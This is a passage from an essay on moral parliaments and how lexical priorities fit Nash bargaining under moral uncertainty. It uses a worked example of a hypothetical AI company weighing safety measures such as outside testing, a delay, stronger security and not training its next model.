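# Bargaining with an uncompromising lexical delegate in a moral parliament

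## Moral parliaments and the delegate that will not trade

A moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is true. The decision maker imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the decision maker thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote over the options, and the decision maker carries out the result. The method works most smoothly when every delegate will give up a little of one thing for enough of another. But some theories contain a priority on which their delegates will not accept any loss, whatever the gain elsewhere, and it is not obvious how a parliament should handle such delegates.

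### Moral uncertainty and two simple rules

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts. A person can know everything relevant about how farms treat pigs and still be unsure whether eating pork is wrong. Philosophers measure this uncertainty with a credence, a number from 0 to 1 representing how probable the decision maker thinks a moral theory is.

The practical problem starts when the theories disagree about the choice at hand. Catholic theologians debated what to do in such cases in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, philosophers returned to the question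 late in the twentieth century, but it drew sustained attention only after Ted Lockhart published a book on it in 2000. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, think that what a person ought to do depends on the moral truth and not on her beliefs about it, so there is no problem to solve. The moral parliament is meant for those who think her credences do matter.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has credence 0.4 in a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie, and 0.3 in a theory that counts the welfare of pigs but treats that of clams as negligible, which favours the linguine. She has credence 0.1 in a theory that counts the welfare of all animals,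 which favours the curry, and 0.2 in a rule against ever eating pork, which permits either of the other dishes.

Under the rule known as "my favourite theory", Kira acts on the theory in which she has most credence, so she orders the pie, although she thinks it 60% likely that this is wrong.

The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in egoism. Each variant has only 9%, so the rule follows egoism. Johan Gustafsson defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014 but gave it up in 2022 because, over a series of choices, it can recommend a course that is worse in expectation on every theory the person takes seriously.

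Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) scores each option under every moral theory, weights each score by the credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest total. It treats moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts, so a theory that assigns high stakes to a choice can outweigh a more probable theory that assigns low ones.

Newberry and Ord think MEC would probably lead Kira to choose the lentil curry, since the pleasure she forgoes is small and the wrongs she might commit are large. But to add the scores, she needs a common scale, and it is hard to see where she would get one. The scale would have to specify how many units of human enjoyment equal one breach of an absolute rule. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, point out that an absolutist theory only classifies acts as permitted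 or forbidden, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank them as better or worse. Defenders of MEC have proposed several repairs, such as rescaling each theory's scores until all have the same statistical spread, but none is generally accepted.

The other long-standing objection to MEC is that it is fanatical. For example, a theory might imply that killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. If someone who follows MEC gives this theory a tiny credence, it may still govern most of her life, because the stakes it assigns are so vast.

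### Where the parliament came from

Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The first public version was a blog post, Bostrom (2009), *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, in which he offers the idea as a metaphor and concedes that it is "a bit under-determined". His example is a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. Her parliament mostly does what the egoists want, but the utilitarian delegates give way on everything they think minor and use their influence on what they think crucial. As a result, she lives selfishly but donates part of her income to research on existential risks.

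In a follow-up comment, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom said that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord had not fully specified this and had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord formalised the idea twelve years after the post, with a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, dropped the voting and modelled the theories purely as bargainers; they leaned tentatively towards MEC. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* describes the methods behind an online version of the parliament, in which delegates divide a charitable budget among projects.

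Much of the appeal is that delegates can bargain without first settling how one theory's values compare with another's, just as two people can bargain over a house without establishing whose happiness counts for more. Each delegate needs only to rank the possible deals and judge, by its own standards, how much better one is than another. A theory's power comes only from its credence, so its delegates can't gain extra seats by declaring every issue a catastrophe.

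The other attraction of a moral parliament is compromise. Suppose two theories have equal credence. Option A scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores 0 and 10, and option C scores 6 on both. If a unit is worth the same on both theories, MEC picks C. If a unit on the first theory is worth two on the second, MEC picks A, with a weighted total of 20 against 18 for C, even though A scores 0 on the second theory. Two delegates with equal power would settle on C either way, since each prefers a sure 6 to an even chance of 10 or 0. Newberry and Ord argue geometrically that MEC, because it adds weighted scores, tends to pick extreme options and picks a middle one only for a narrow range of weights.

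In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord imagine a hundred delegates, split 40, 30, 10 and 20. Sixty of them strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry, though few would put it first. The parliament most plausibly chooses the curry, but they acknowledge that this is an informed guess, because the story has too little structure for a formal verdict.

Bargaining depends on the delegates having something to exchange. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a single decision in which option A is vastly worse than B according to one theory, but very slightly better according to a slightly more probable theory. If nothing else is on the agenda, the delegates with the most at stake have no concession to offer, and the majority chooses A despite being nearly indifferent.

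### Caring a great deal and refusing to trade

The 60 delegates who strongly oppose the pork pie include the 30 for vertebrate welfare and the 20 for the rule against pork. When the parliament votes on a single dinner, the two groups' objections look the same. Suppose instead that it settles a whole year of dinners along with Kira's charitable giving. The human-welfare delegates want her to have one pork pie, on her birthday, and in return they offer a donation to a campaign for better conditions on pig farms. The vertebrate-welfare delegates refuse £10, hesitate at £100 and accept £1,000, because a donation that large spares pigs far more suffering than one pie causes. The delegates for the rule against pork refuse £1,000 and would refuse £1 million. They may well think the campaign is an excellent cause, but they don't accept that any donation makes up for eating the pie.

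The vertebrate-welfare delegates care a great deal about their cause, but they would trade some of it for a large enough gain elsewhere. The delegates for the rule against pork are lexical delegates, who sort what they care about into two tiers and put any gain on the first, however small, above every possible gain on the second. The word comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter counts only when the first letters are the same. John Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" in 1971 when discussing how to reconcile competing principles of justice. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* starts from the standard illustration, the view that one must never take an innocent life to spare people mild headaches, however many people and headaches there are. Giving something a very large weight does not make it lexical. Someone who holds that killing one innocent person is a thousand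 times as bad as letting one die could still accept killing one to save more than a thousand, while a delegate with killing on its first tier and letting die on its second would refuse however many could be saved.

A lexical delegate refuses to trade across tiers because of its preferences, not as a bargaining tactic. It need not hold out for everything. If it cannot get a year without pork, it may still prefer one pork dinner to fifty, depending on exactly what its priority forbids. It can also be generous. The delegates for the rule against pork would give up the clams, the wine and the entire charity budget for one fewer pork dinner, since all three concessions are on their second tier.

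There are still reasons to expect a method built on compromise to struggle with a lexical delegate. The most technical reason is that bargaining rules usually require a measure of how much each delegate gains. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, maximizes the product of these gains. They are usually measured by offering the delegate a choice between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between its best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome that makes the two options equally good fixes where the middling outcome sits on that delegate's scale.

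A delegate for the rule against pork ranks no pork and a large donation to a good cause first, no pork and no donation second, and pork last. It prefers the second outcome to a gamble between the first and last if the gamble carries any risk of pork, and prefers the gamble only if the first outcome is certain. No probability of the first outcome makes the delegate indifferent, so its preferences cannot be placed on a utility scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that their model assumes every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which guarantee that such a probability exists, and that they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to do without this assumption. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise restrict their model to theories that measure the differences between options on a regular scale.

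The LessWrong participant raised a second difficulty, which would remain even with perfect measurement. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the decision maker pushes a man named George into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push him and 90% in a theory that forbids it. One delegate wants to maximize the probability of a push and the other wants to minimize it, so no contract could benefit both. A lexical delegate is in the same position whenever the only issue being negotiated is its first tier and the other side wants the opposite.

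A moral parliament allots seats by credence, so even a rigid lexical theory gets a seat if people have some credence in it. Plenty of people have some credence in the view that certain things should never be traded away, and a method that works only if it excludes that view's delegates does not handle these people's uncertainty. Critics have long argued that lexical priorities give absurd advice under risk, because nearly every act carries some tiny chance of violating them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simplest way of modelling them "implausibly fanatical". But Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations with existing tools from decision theory.

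### An AI company and four safety measures

Suppose an AI company is deciding which safety measures to adopt, and its leaders are unsure what the company most fundamentally owes, and to whom. They have credence 0.2 in a theory on which the company must above all avoid exposing the public to catastrophic risk. The non-endangerment delegate represents this theory. It is a lexical delegate whose first tier is not exposing the public to that risk and whose second tier is everything else it cares about. The leaders have credence 0.8 in a theory that centres on the company's obligations to investors and customers. The commercial delegate represents this theory and weighs gains against losses in the ordinary way.

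Four measures are on the table.

| Measure | Cost | Risk cut |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 2 | 30 |
| A short delay | 6 | 20 |
| Stronger security | 12 | 20 |
| Not training the next model | 80 | 30 |
| All four | 100 | 100 |

All the numbers, including the credences, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and describe no real company. A measure's risk cut is the percentage of avoidable risk it removes, where avoidable risk is the risk that all four measures together would remove. Its cost is the percentage of the commercial delegate's stake in the safety measures that the delegate gives up if the company adopts it. Each column adds up to 100, but the scales are separate, so a point of risk is not necessarily worth a point of cost. The company may adopt any combination of measures. The example assumes that their costs and risk cuts add up, though those of real measures would not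 do so as neatly.

The non-endangerment delegate has a credence of 0.2, so a natural benchmark is that it wins 20% of the available safety. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a similar intuition about charity, that someone with a given credence in a theory should spend that share of her resources as the theory recommends. But a fifth of the resources may not produce exactly a fifth of the safety, and the table gives some reason to expect more. Outside testing removes as much risk as not training the next model, at a small fraction of the cost, so the commercial delegate could concede a good deal of safety without losing much. The non-endangerment delegate would also give up anything on its second tier in exchange.

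But the lexical delegate may have nothing on its second tier that the commercial delegate wants, and it faces an opponent with four times its credence, so it could end up with less than 20%, or with nothing. It would also be troubling if a delegate with a fifth of the credence won every measure on the list simply because it refuses to weigh safety against anything else. The parliament would then have allowed the fanaticism it was supposed to prevent.

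## Stating what the delegate refuses to give up

Before the non-endangerment delegate can bargain, the modeller has to write down how it ranks the options. The rule "Do not expose the public to catastrophic risk" does not settle how to compare two plans that both leave some risk. Suppose the company offers outside testing, a short delay and stronger security, which together remove 70% of the avoidable risk, but insists on training the next model. Three delegates could all refuse to trade safety for money and still disagree about how good this offer is.

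### Three forms of lexical priority

A minimiser prefers whichever option has the lower probability of catastrophe, however small the difference. It consults its second tier only if the probabilities are exactly equal. To a minimiser, the 70% offer is far better than nothing, and a 71% offer would be better still, whatever had to be sacrificed for the extra point. It will give up one reduction in risk for a larger one. For example, it would give up the short delay, which removes 20% of the avoidable risk, if the company agreed not to train the next model, which removes 30%.

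On the first tier, an all-or-nothing absolutist cares only about whether any exposure remains, so the 70% offer ties with doing nothing and the second tier decides between them. The modeller has to define "any exposure" carefully. The four measures together remove all the avoidable risk, but some unavoidable risk presumably remains. An absolutist who objects to that too has no first-tier reason to want even the full package.

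A threshold holder has a level of risk it can accept, and once the risk is below that level, it decides by its second-tier considerations. The modeller has to choose the level and decide whether, above it, the delegate prefers less risk to more or treats all amounts alike. The modeller also has to decide whether risk below the level still counts as an ordinary second-tier consideration or stops counting.

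| Delegate | First-tier ranking of risk cuts |
|---|---|
| Minimiser | 100, then 70, then 50, then 30, then 0 |
| All-or-nothing absolutist (avoidable risk only) | 100 first; 70, 50, 30 and 0 tie |
| Threshold holder, content with 50 | 100, 70 and 50 tie; 30 and 0 rank lower |

All three differ from a stubborn negotiator, who demands all four measures and rejects anything less in the hope of getting more. One way to tell them apart is to offer outside testing alone and ask for nothing in return. The minimiser accepts at once, because a 30% cut is better than no cut. The stubborn negotiator refuses, despite also preferring the cut to nothing.

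The absolutist is harder to distinguish from the stubborn negotiator, since neither is satisfied with 70%. But if the company proved that it could not go beyond 70%, the stubborn negotiator would have no reason to hold out and would accept. The absolutist would still see no first-tier gain in the offer and would give it up for a trivial benefit on its second tier. Other things being equal, all three forms of lexical delegate accept any improvement on their first tier, but they differ over what counts as an improvement. Stubbornness concerns how a delegate negotiates, so it belongs in the assumptions about what happens if talks fail, not in the delegate's ranking.

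### When every option carries some risk

The rankings look simple when the modeller knows which options are safe. But in practice almost every act has some chance of contributing to a catastrophe, which critics consider a fatal objection to lexical priority.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raises this problem for theories that forbid some kind of act whatever the consequences. (This is Michael Smith, not the Martin Smith who wrote about lives and headaches.) In the paper's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent but allows killing a deliberate attacker has to say how probable the skier's innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

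Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that many absolutists would allow the shot even if the skier were innocent, so he prefers a less controversial case. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts are never completely certain of guilt, so if punishment requires certainty, they can never punish anyone. Without that requirement, a working system of criminal justice will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

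Huemer argues that a lexical theory can treat risk in only three ways. It can apply its priority whenever there is any chance of a violation. For someone who thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong, this rules out every act, since any act might break a promise she has forgotten making. It can apply the priority only when a violation is certain, but then the priority will almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Or it can set a probability threshold between these two extremes.

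Some option always has the lowest risk, so a minimiser always has a permissible option. But its second tier almost never affects the choice. Hiring one engineer instead of another, or changing the office's internet provider, might shift the probability of catastrophe by a billionth, and a minimiser would decide on that difference alone. Huemer gives the parallel case of a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any amount of help for people whose lives are barely worth living. Almost anyone has some minuscule chance of producing a masterpiece if trained and paid to try, so by this ranking the donor should give everything to art and nothing to the poor.

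The absolutist has the opposite problem. A common model of its view gives a violation infinite disvalue, so any positive probability of a violation is an infinite expected loss. Martin Smith describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance that the drug itself kills the patient is 20% for one, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the last. All three have an expected value of minus infinity, so under this model they are equally good and the doctor may prescribe any of them. An absolutist delegate's first tier would likewise rank reckless and careful plans equally, which would make the delegate useless to a company that cannot eliminate risk.

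### Small risks that add up

A delegate with a risk threshold can make ordinary decisions, and its priority still binds when a risk is large. But it runs into difficulty when it makes more than one decision. Suppose an absolutist will shoot a threatening skier only if the skier has less than a 10% chance of being innocent. Two skiers threaten two separate groups, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. The absolutist may shoot either one. But if the chances are independent, shooting both carries a 15% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit. A threshold can therefore allow each of several acts but forbid doing them all, which is called the agglomeration problem.

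Huemer thinks this violates an obvious principle. If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both. The principle is consistent with the most obvious apparent counterexample, a bomb that goes off if the disposal officer cuts both the red and blue wires but is harmless if she cuts only one. Whether it is right to cut one wire depends on whether she cuts the other, while the two skiers are not connected in this way.

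An AI company could run into the same problem by releasing one model after another. If its threshold holder accepts any release with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, it will accept ten releases at 0.9% each. Assuming the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 8.6%.

The problem also arises when a priority favours doing something. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 and two struggling artists who need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which art takes priority over poverty relief. Considered separately, each $10,000 should go to the poor, but the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the threshold, so the whole sum should go to the artists. Similarly, a delegate that ignored any safety measure removing less than 25% of the avoidable risk would turn down the short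 delay and then stronger security, although together they remove 40%.

One repair is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence of acts. Huemer again uses the courts to object. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of ever punishing an innocent person, and juries convict only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is at most 1 in 10,000. The courts could still exceed the limit after little more than a thousand convictions. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If each jury must count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every conviction in the country. If each jury counts only its own risks, one that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

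These consequences are less absurd for a company than for a court. A 1% limit on the total risk from ten releases is an ordinary risk budget, and would allow each release about 0.1%. But the budget would eventually run out, and the modeller would have to decide whether a rival's releases also count against it.

Another repair limits the risk to each person instead of the risk that someone will be harmed. Courts can then keep convicting people, since any given citizen faces little risk of wrongful punishment. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer fire a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10% per person forbids the shot but allows the missile. The repair also fails when several acts endanger the same person, as Huemer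 notes, so it is especially unsuitable for catastrophic risk, where each new release may endanger everyone again.

### Ignoring what is sufficiently improbable

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) gives the fullest defence of lexical priorities among these sources. The thesis includes the argument of *Moral priorities under risk*. Its main example is an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. A higher limit would please passengers but might kill pedestrians who misjudge the cars' speed, and the official thinks no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death.

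Lee-Stronach gives each outcome two finite scores, one for safety and one for satisfaction, instead of an infinite penalty for deaths. The official chooses the option with the higher expected safety score and uses expected satisfaction only to break a tie. Suppose pedestrians have a 5% chance of being careless, and carelessness scores −1,000 for safety at the higher limit and −2 at the current one. The expected safety scores are −50 and −0.1, so she keeps the current limit. With an infinite penalty she could not have ranked the two options, because both are risky.

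This official differs from the minimiser only in counting how bad the harm would be as well as how probable it is, and she has the same problem. Lee-Stronach changes the numbers so that a higher limit would make pedestrians far more alert. The chance of carelessness is now 0.1% at the higher limit and 45% at the current one, which gives expected safety scores of −1 and −0.9 respectively. She must still keep the current limit, because of the 0.1% chance of carelessness at the higher one.

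Lee-Stronach's solution is to ignore sufficiently improbable possibilities, since an official who investigated every conspiracy theory would not make the public safer. The cutoff depends on the stakes, the quality of the official's evidence and the time she has. It should be the one that would produce the best expected results if she followed it as a rule. If she ignores anything with odds longer than 1 to 99 against the most probable alternative, she leaves out carelessness at the higher limit. That limit's expected safety score becomes 0, and she raises the limit.

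The example also shows why a non-endangerment delegate should be wary of this solution. The official ignores the possibility that accounts for all the expected harm of the higher limit. Catastrophes tend to be improbable and extremely harmful, so a cutoff that is sensible for traffic could make the delegate ignore nearly everything it cares about. Lee-Stronach can reply that higher stakes call for a lower cutoff. But a lower cutoff excludes fewer everyday risks, so the delegate behaves more like a minimiser again.

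Lee-Stronach argues that the contradiction in the agglomeration problem comes from describing the decision in two ways at once. Suppose the official can ignore the chance that pedestrians are careless on weekdays and the chance that they are careless at weekends, but not the chance that they are careless at some point in the week. She has to decide whether she is concerned with each particular risk or with the total, and either choice gives her one consistent answer. She should look at particular risks if some groups bear more than their share of the danger. If the danger is spread evenly, as with a nuclear disaster, the total may be what matters.

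For an AI company's risk to the public, this argument suggests using the total risk. But it only covers possibilities that the official considers together in a single decision. Lee-Stronach treats risks that build up over a series of decisions as a separate problem, and a company that releases a new model every few months faces that problem.

Martin Smith accepts much of this approach but finds another weakness in it. A rule might let people ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 5 million. If someone picks at random from ten million pills, of which ten are poisoned and the rest cure headaches, "taking a poisoned pill" has a probability of 1 in a million, so the rule doesn't let them ignore it. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and they may ignore all ten. Lee-Stronach measures improbability against the most probable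 alternative, which guarantees that some outcome is left to consider, but Smith shows that finer descriptions can still change the verdict. A company could mislead itself in the same way. If it listed twenty independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and dismissed them one by one, it would have dismissed a total risk of about 2%.

Smith's remedy is to let people ignore an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would call for special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car is abnormal. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some is not, however large the pile, and dividing the outcome more finely does not make it abnormal. This stops the trick with the list, but it means that nobody could ignore a single poisoned pill among ten million, although they could ignore an equally probable car crash. The remedy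 would also be hard to apply to a new technology, since people may not agree on what a normal outcome would be.

### Rules about acts instead of probabilities

Absolutists can also avoid thresholds by forbidding only intentional harm, since people usually know what they intend even when they do not know what will happen. Smith and Jackson answer that nobody has infallible knowledge of his own intentions. Huemer adds that someone who knows he intends to harm a particular person may still not know whether that person is innocent. A simpler objection in the non-endangerment delegate's case is that AI companies do not intend catastrophes, so a ban on intentional ones would never stop the company from doing anything.

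Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also focuses on intentional acts but does not limit the rules to intended harm. On his view, risk changes what kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and each can have its own rule. He rejects the assumption that a risky act is a fraction of a forbidden one, with the fraction given by the probability. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than someone he fires at from ten metres away. Even so, shooting at someone counts as endangering him, while giving him a lift does not.

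The categories have vague boundaries, so Tenenbaum finds it plausible that a tiny difference in risk cannot by itself make a forbidden act permissible. For example, if it is wrong to shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire, it is still wrong if you move the gun a millimetre to one side.

Tenenbaum accepts that acceptable acts can add up to an unacceptable one, and regards this as an advantage of his view. He imagines taking his dog to an office where one colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague would be in danger only if stuck in a lift with the dog, so an occasional visit is fine. Then he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day. Each trip is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day is a further act that endangers the colleague. Once he knows he is doing this, he cannot defend himself by saying that each trip is safe. An AI company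 with a policy of frequent releases would be in the same position, so its delegate could accept an individual release and still oppose the policy.

But the company cannot tell from this when to stop. Tenenbaum thinks the operator may still bring the dog on rare occasions, but his theory does not determine how rare. The theory also does not clearly distinguish sequences that form a new kind of act from sequences that do not. He says that firing six revolvers at someone, each with one bullet in its six chambers, is no better than firing one revolver once with four bullets in it, since the risk is about the same. But he considers setting up a criminal justice system essentially different from holding a single trial. A critic could suspect that he classifies acts to fit verdicts he has already reached.

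Tenenbaum's sample rule on endangering people is not lexical, because it allows endangerment "in order to secure a very significant good". A delegate who followed it would demand a lot in return but would still trade. If a modeller removes the exception, the delegate becomes something close to a threshold holder with a vague threshold. Such a delegate would be hard to include in a formal bargain because, as Lloyd explains in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, the Nash bargaining solution needs numerical scores that behave consistently under risk.

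### Choosing a form and testing it

The modeller should choose the form that fits the delegate's moral theory. A minimiser suits a theory on which less danger is always better. The modeller then has to accept that no commercial benefit can justify even a tiny increase in risk. An absolutist suits a theory on which exposing the public to any danger is wrong and the amount makes no difference. The modeller then has to accept that a company which cannot avoid all exposure has no first-tier reason to reduce it. A threshold holder suits a theory on which people have a claim to reasonable safety but not to perfect safety. The modeller then has to specify a numerical limit, the period it covers and the acts that count towards the total.

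If the modeller picks the wrong form, the mistake usually shows up when the delegate considers decisions outside the original example. The modeller can test the ranking on a trivial choice, such as which internet provider to use. If the delegate treats this as a safety question and nothing else can influence its answer, the priority is too sensitive. The modeller can also test the ranking on a reckless plan and a careful plan that both leave some risk. If the first tier ranks them equally, the priority has no effect. A threshold can pass both tests and still fail when the company repeats a decision many times, so the modeller should also check how the delegate judges a hundred small risks in a row.

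The non-endangerment delegate in the AI company example is most naturally read as a minimiser, because it puts any gain in safety, however small, above everything on its second tier. It avoids the minimiser's usual problem only because the numbers are coarse. The short delay and stronger security each remove exactly 20% of the avoidable risk, so the delegate can choose between them on other grounds. Realistic estimates would almost never tie. Rounding them to the nearest percentage point would bring the ties back but also create a hidden threshold. A hundred decisions that each added 0.4 points of risk would all round to zero, yet together they would undo the delay and the security improvements.

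## Calculating a bargain when one delegate ranks safety above everything else

The non-endangerment delegate wants the largest possible risk cut, and the commercial delegate wants the lowest possible cost. To pick one option as the outcome of their bargain, the modeller needs a solution rule, usually the Nash bargaining solution. It gives a definite answer for the company's four safety measures as long as the modeller leaves out the non-endangerment delegate's second tier. With the second tier included, the formula no longer works, and every repair that economists and philosophers have suggested loses something.

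### Nash's axioms and the credence-weighted formula

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. His 1950 paper does not follow their offers and threats. It states conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet and works out which rule meets them. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the four conditions, or axioms, in their modern form:

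- Pareto optimality: no other option is better for one bargainer without being worse for another.
- Symmetry: if swapping the bargainers would leave the problem unchanged, they do equally well.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one bargainer's utility does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if the bargainers would choose an option from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that contains it, provided the disagreement point stays the same.

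Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is to choose the option with the largest product of the bargainers' gains over the disagreement point. Contraction independence is the most disputed axiom. Critics object that a bargainer whose best option disappears may reasonably lower its aspirations, even if nobody expected to get that option.

Symmetry does not suit a parliament in which one theory has four times the credence of another. Without it, the other three axioms allow a family of weighted rules, in which each gain is raised to a power representing that bargainer's strength. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the credences as the powers, so the parliament picks the option a that maximises

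(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − uₙ(d))^pₙ

where uᵢ(a) is theory i's score for the option, uᵢ(d) is its score for the disagreement point and pᵢ is the credence in the theory. Nothing in the axioms requires the weights to be credences, and Lloyd considers this step undermotivated.

The formula doesn't require theories to share a common scale. If one theory multiplies all its scores by 10, every option's product is multiplied by 10^pᵢ, so the same option wins. If a theory adds 10 to all its scores, subtracting the disagreement score cancels the addition. Splitting a theory into identical copies that share its credence doesn't change the result either. Two identical theories with credences of 0.1 and 0.3 contribute x^0.1 × x^0.3 = x^0.4, the same as a single theory with credence 0.4.

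When there are only two options and each delegate favours a different one, the bargain is a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory that favours it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 takes the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, so each delegate's fallback is the option it likes less. If each delegate scores its worse option 0 and its better option 1, a lottery that gives the first delegate's favourite a chance of λ is worth λ to that delegate and 1 − λ to the other. With credence p in the first theory, the product λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p) is largest when p/λ = (1 − p)/(1 − λ), so λ = p. Someone with 10% credence in the theory that favours pushing George in front of the trolley would therefore hold a lottery with a 10% chance of a push.

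More options leave more room for compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. One is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another has these values reversed, and the third is worth 0.7 to both. The bargaining solution is the third option whenever credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Solving the company's problem

The formula requires scores that reflect how a delegate ranks gambles. The reduction in risk is such a score for the non-endangerment delegate's first tier. At that tier, the delegate wants to minimise the overall probability of catastrophe, and a 50% chance of removing 60% of the avoidable risk leaves the same overall probability as removing 30% for certain. The modeller has to make an assumption about the commercial delegate, and the simplest is that it ranks gambles over cost by their expected cost.

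The anti-utopia point combines each delegate's worst result on the Pareto frontier, which is a risk cut of 0 for the non-endangerment delegate and a cost of 100 for the commercial delegate. The non-endangerment delegate's gain is therefore the risk cut, and the commercial delegate's gain is 100 minus the cost. Adding the measures in order of risk removed per point of cost gives the following results.

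| Package | Risk cut | 100 − cost | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outside testing | 30 | 98 | 77.3 |
| Testing and a short delay | 50 | 92 | 81.4 |
| Testing, delay and stronger security | 70 | 80 | 77.9 |
| All four | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Outside testing is easy to justify, because without any measures the non-endangerment delegate gains nothing and the product is zero. The short delay raises that delegate's gain from 30 to 50, which multiplies the product by (50/30)^0.2, or about 1.11. It also lowers the commercial delegate's gain from 98 to 92, which multiplies the product by (92/98)^0.8, or about 0.95. The product rises by 5% overall, so the company adopts the delay. For stronger security, the same two factors are 1.07 and 0.89, a net fall of about 4%, so the company rejects it. Not training the next model would reduce the commercial delegate's gain to zero,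 and the product with it.

The solution is outside testing and a short delay, which together cut risk by 50 at a cost of 8. None of the other packages does better, and neither does any lottery over them.

This result depends on the commercial delegate's attitude to risk. Suppose it is risk-averse and its score is the square root of (100 minus the cost). The best of the sixteen packages then also includes stronger security, cutting risk by 70 at a cost of 20. Nash's rule generally favours a bargainer whose opponent is more risk-averse, and Lloyd thinks this feature has no place in moral decision-making. In his example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, the formula splits her money 60 to 40. If the health theory values money by its square root, its charities get only half.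 Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's charities should get less money because the theory is risk-averse.

The form of the lexical priority matters even more. An all-or-nothing absolutist gains nothing on its first tier from any package except all four measures, so the only options to bargain over are adopting all four and adopting none. By Proposition 1, the company should then hold a lottery with a 20% chance of all four and an 80% chance of none. The expected risk cut is 20, compared with a certain 50 for the minimiser.

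Many people would find such a lottery a poor substitute for a compromise, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash approach. If both theories are risk-neutral, the approach treats splitting a charitable budget between two causes as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin toss. Lloyd is less sure that the result is implausible.

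### Why the second tier does not fit

Suppose the non-endangerment delegate also wants the company to protect its users' private data, as a second-tier goal. Of the four measures, only stronger security helps protect that data. Testing with stronger security and testing with the delay each remove 50% of the avoidable risk, so the delegate prefers the package with security. It prefers either package to testing alone, which removes only 30%.

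Like those of the delegates for the rule against pork, these preferences violate the continuity (or Archimedean) axiom of expected utility theory, because no gamble between the best and worst options beats the middle one. Let A be testing with security, B testing with the delay, and C testing alone. In a gamble between A and C, even a 0.1% chance of C lowers the expected risk cut to 49.98, so the delegate prefers B to the gamble.

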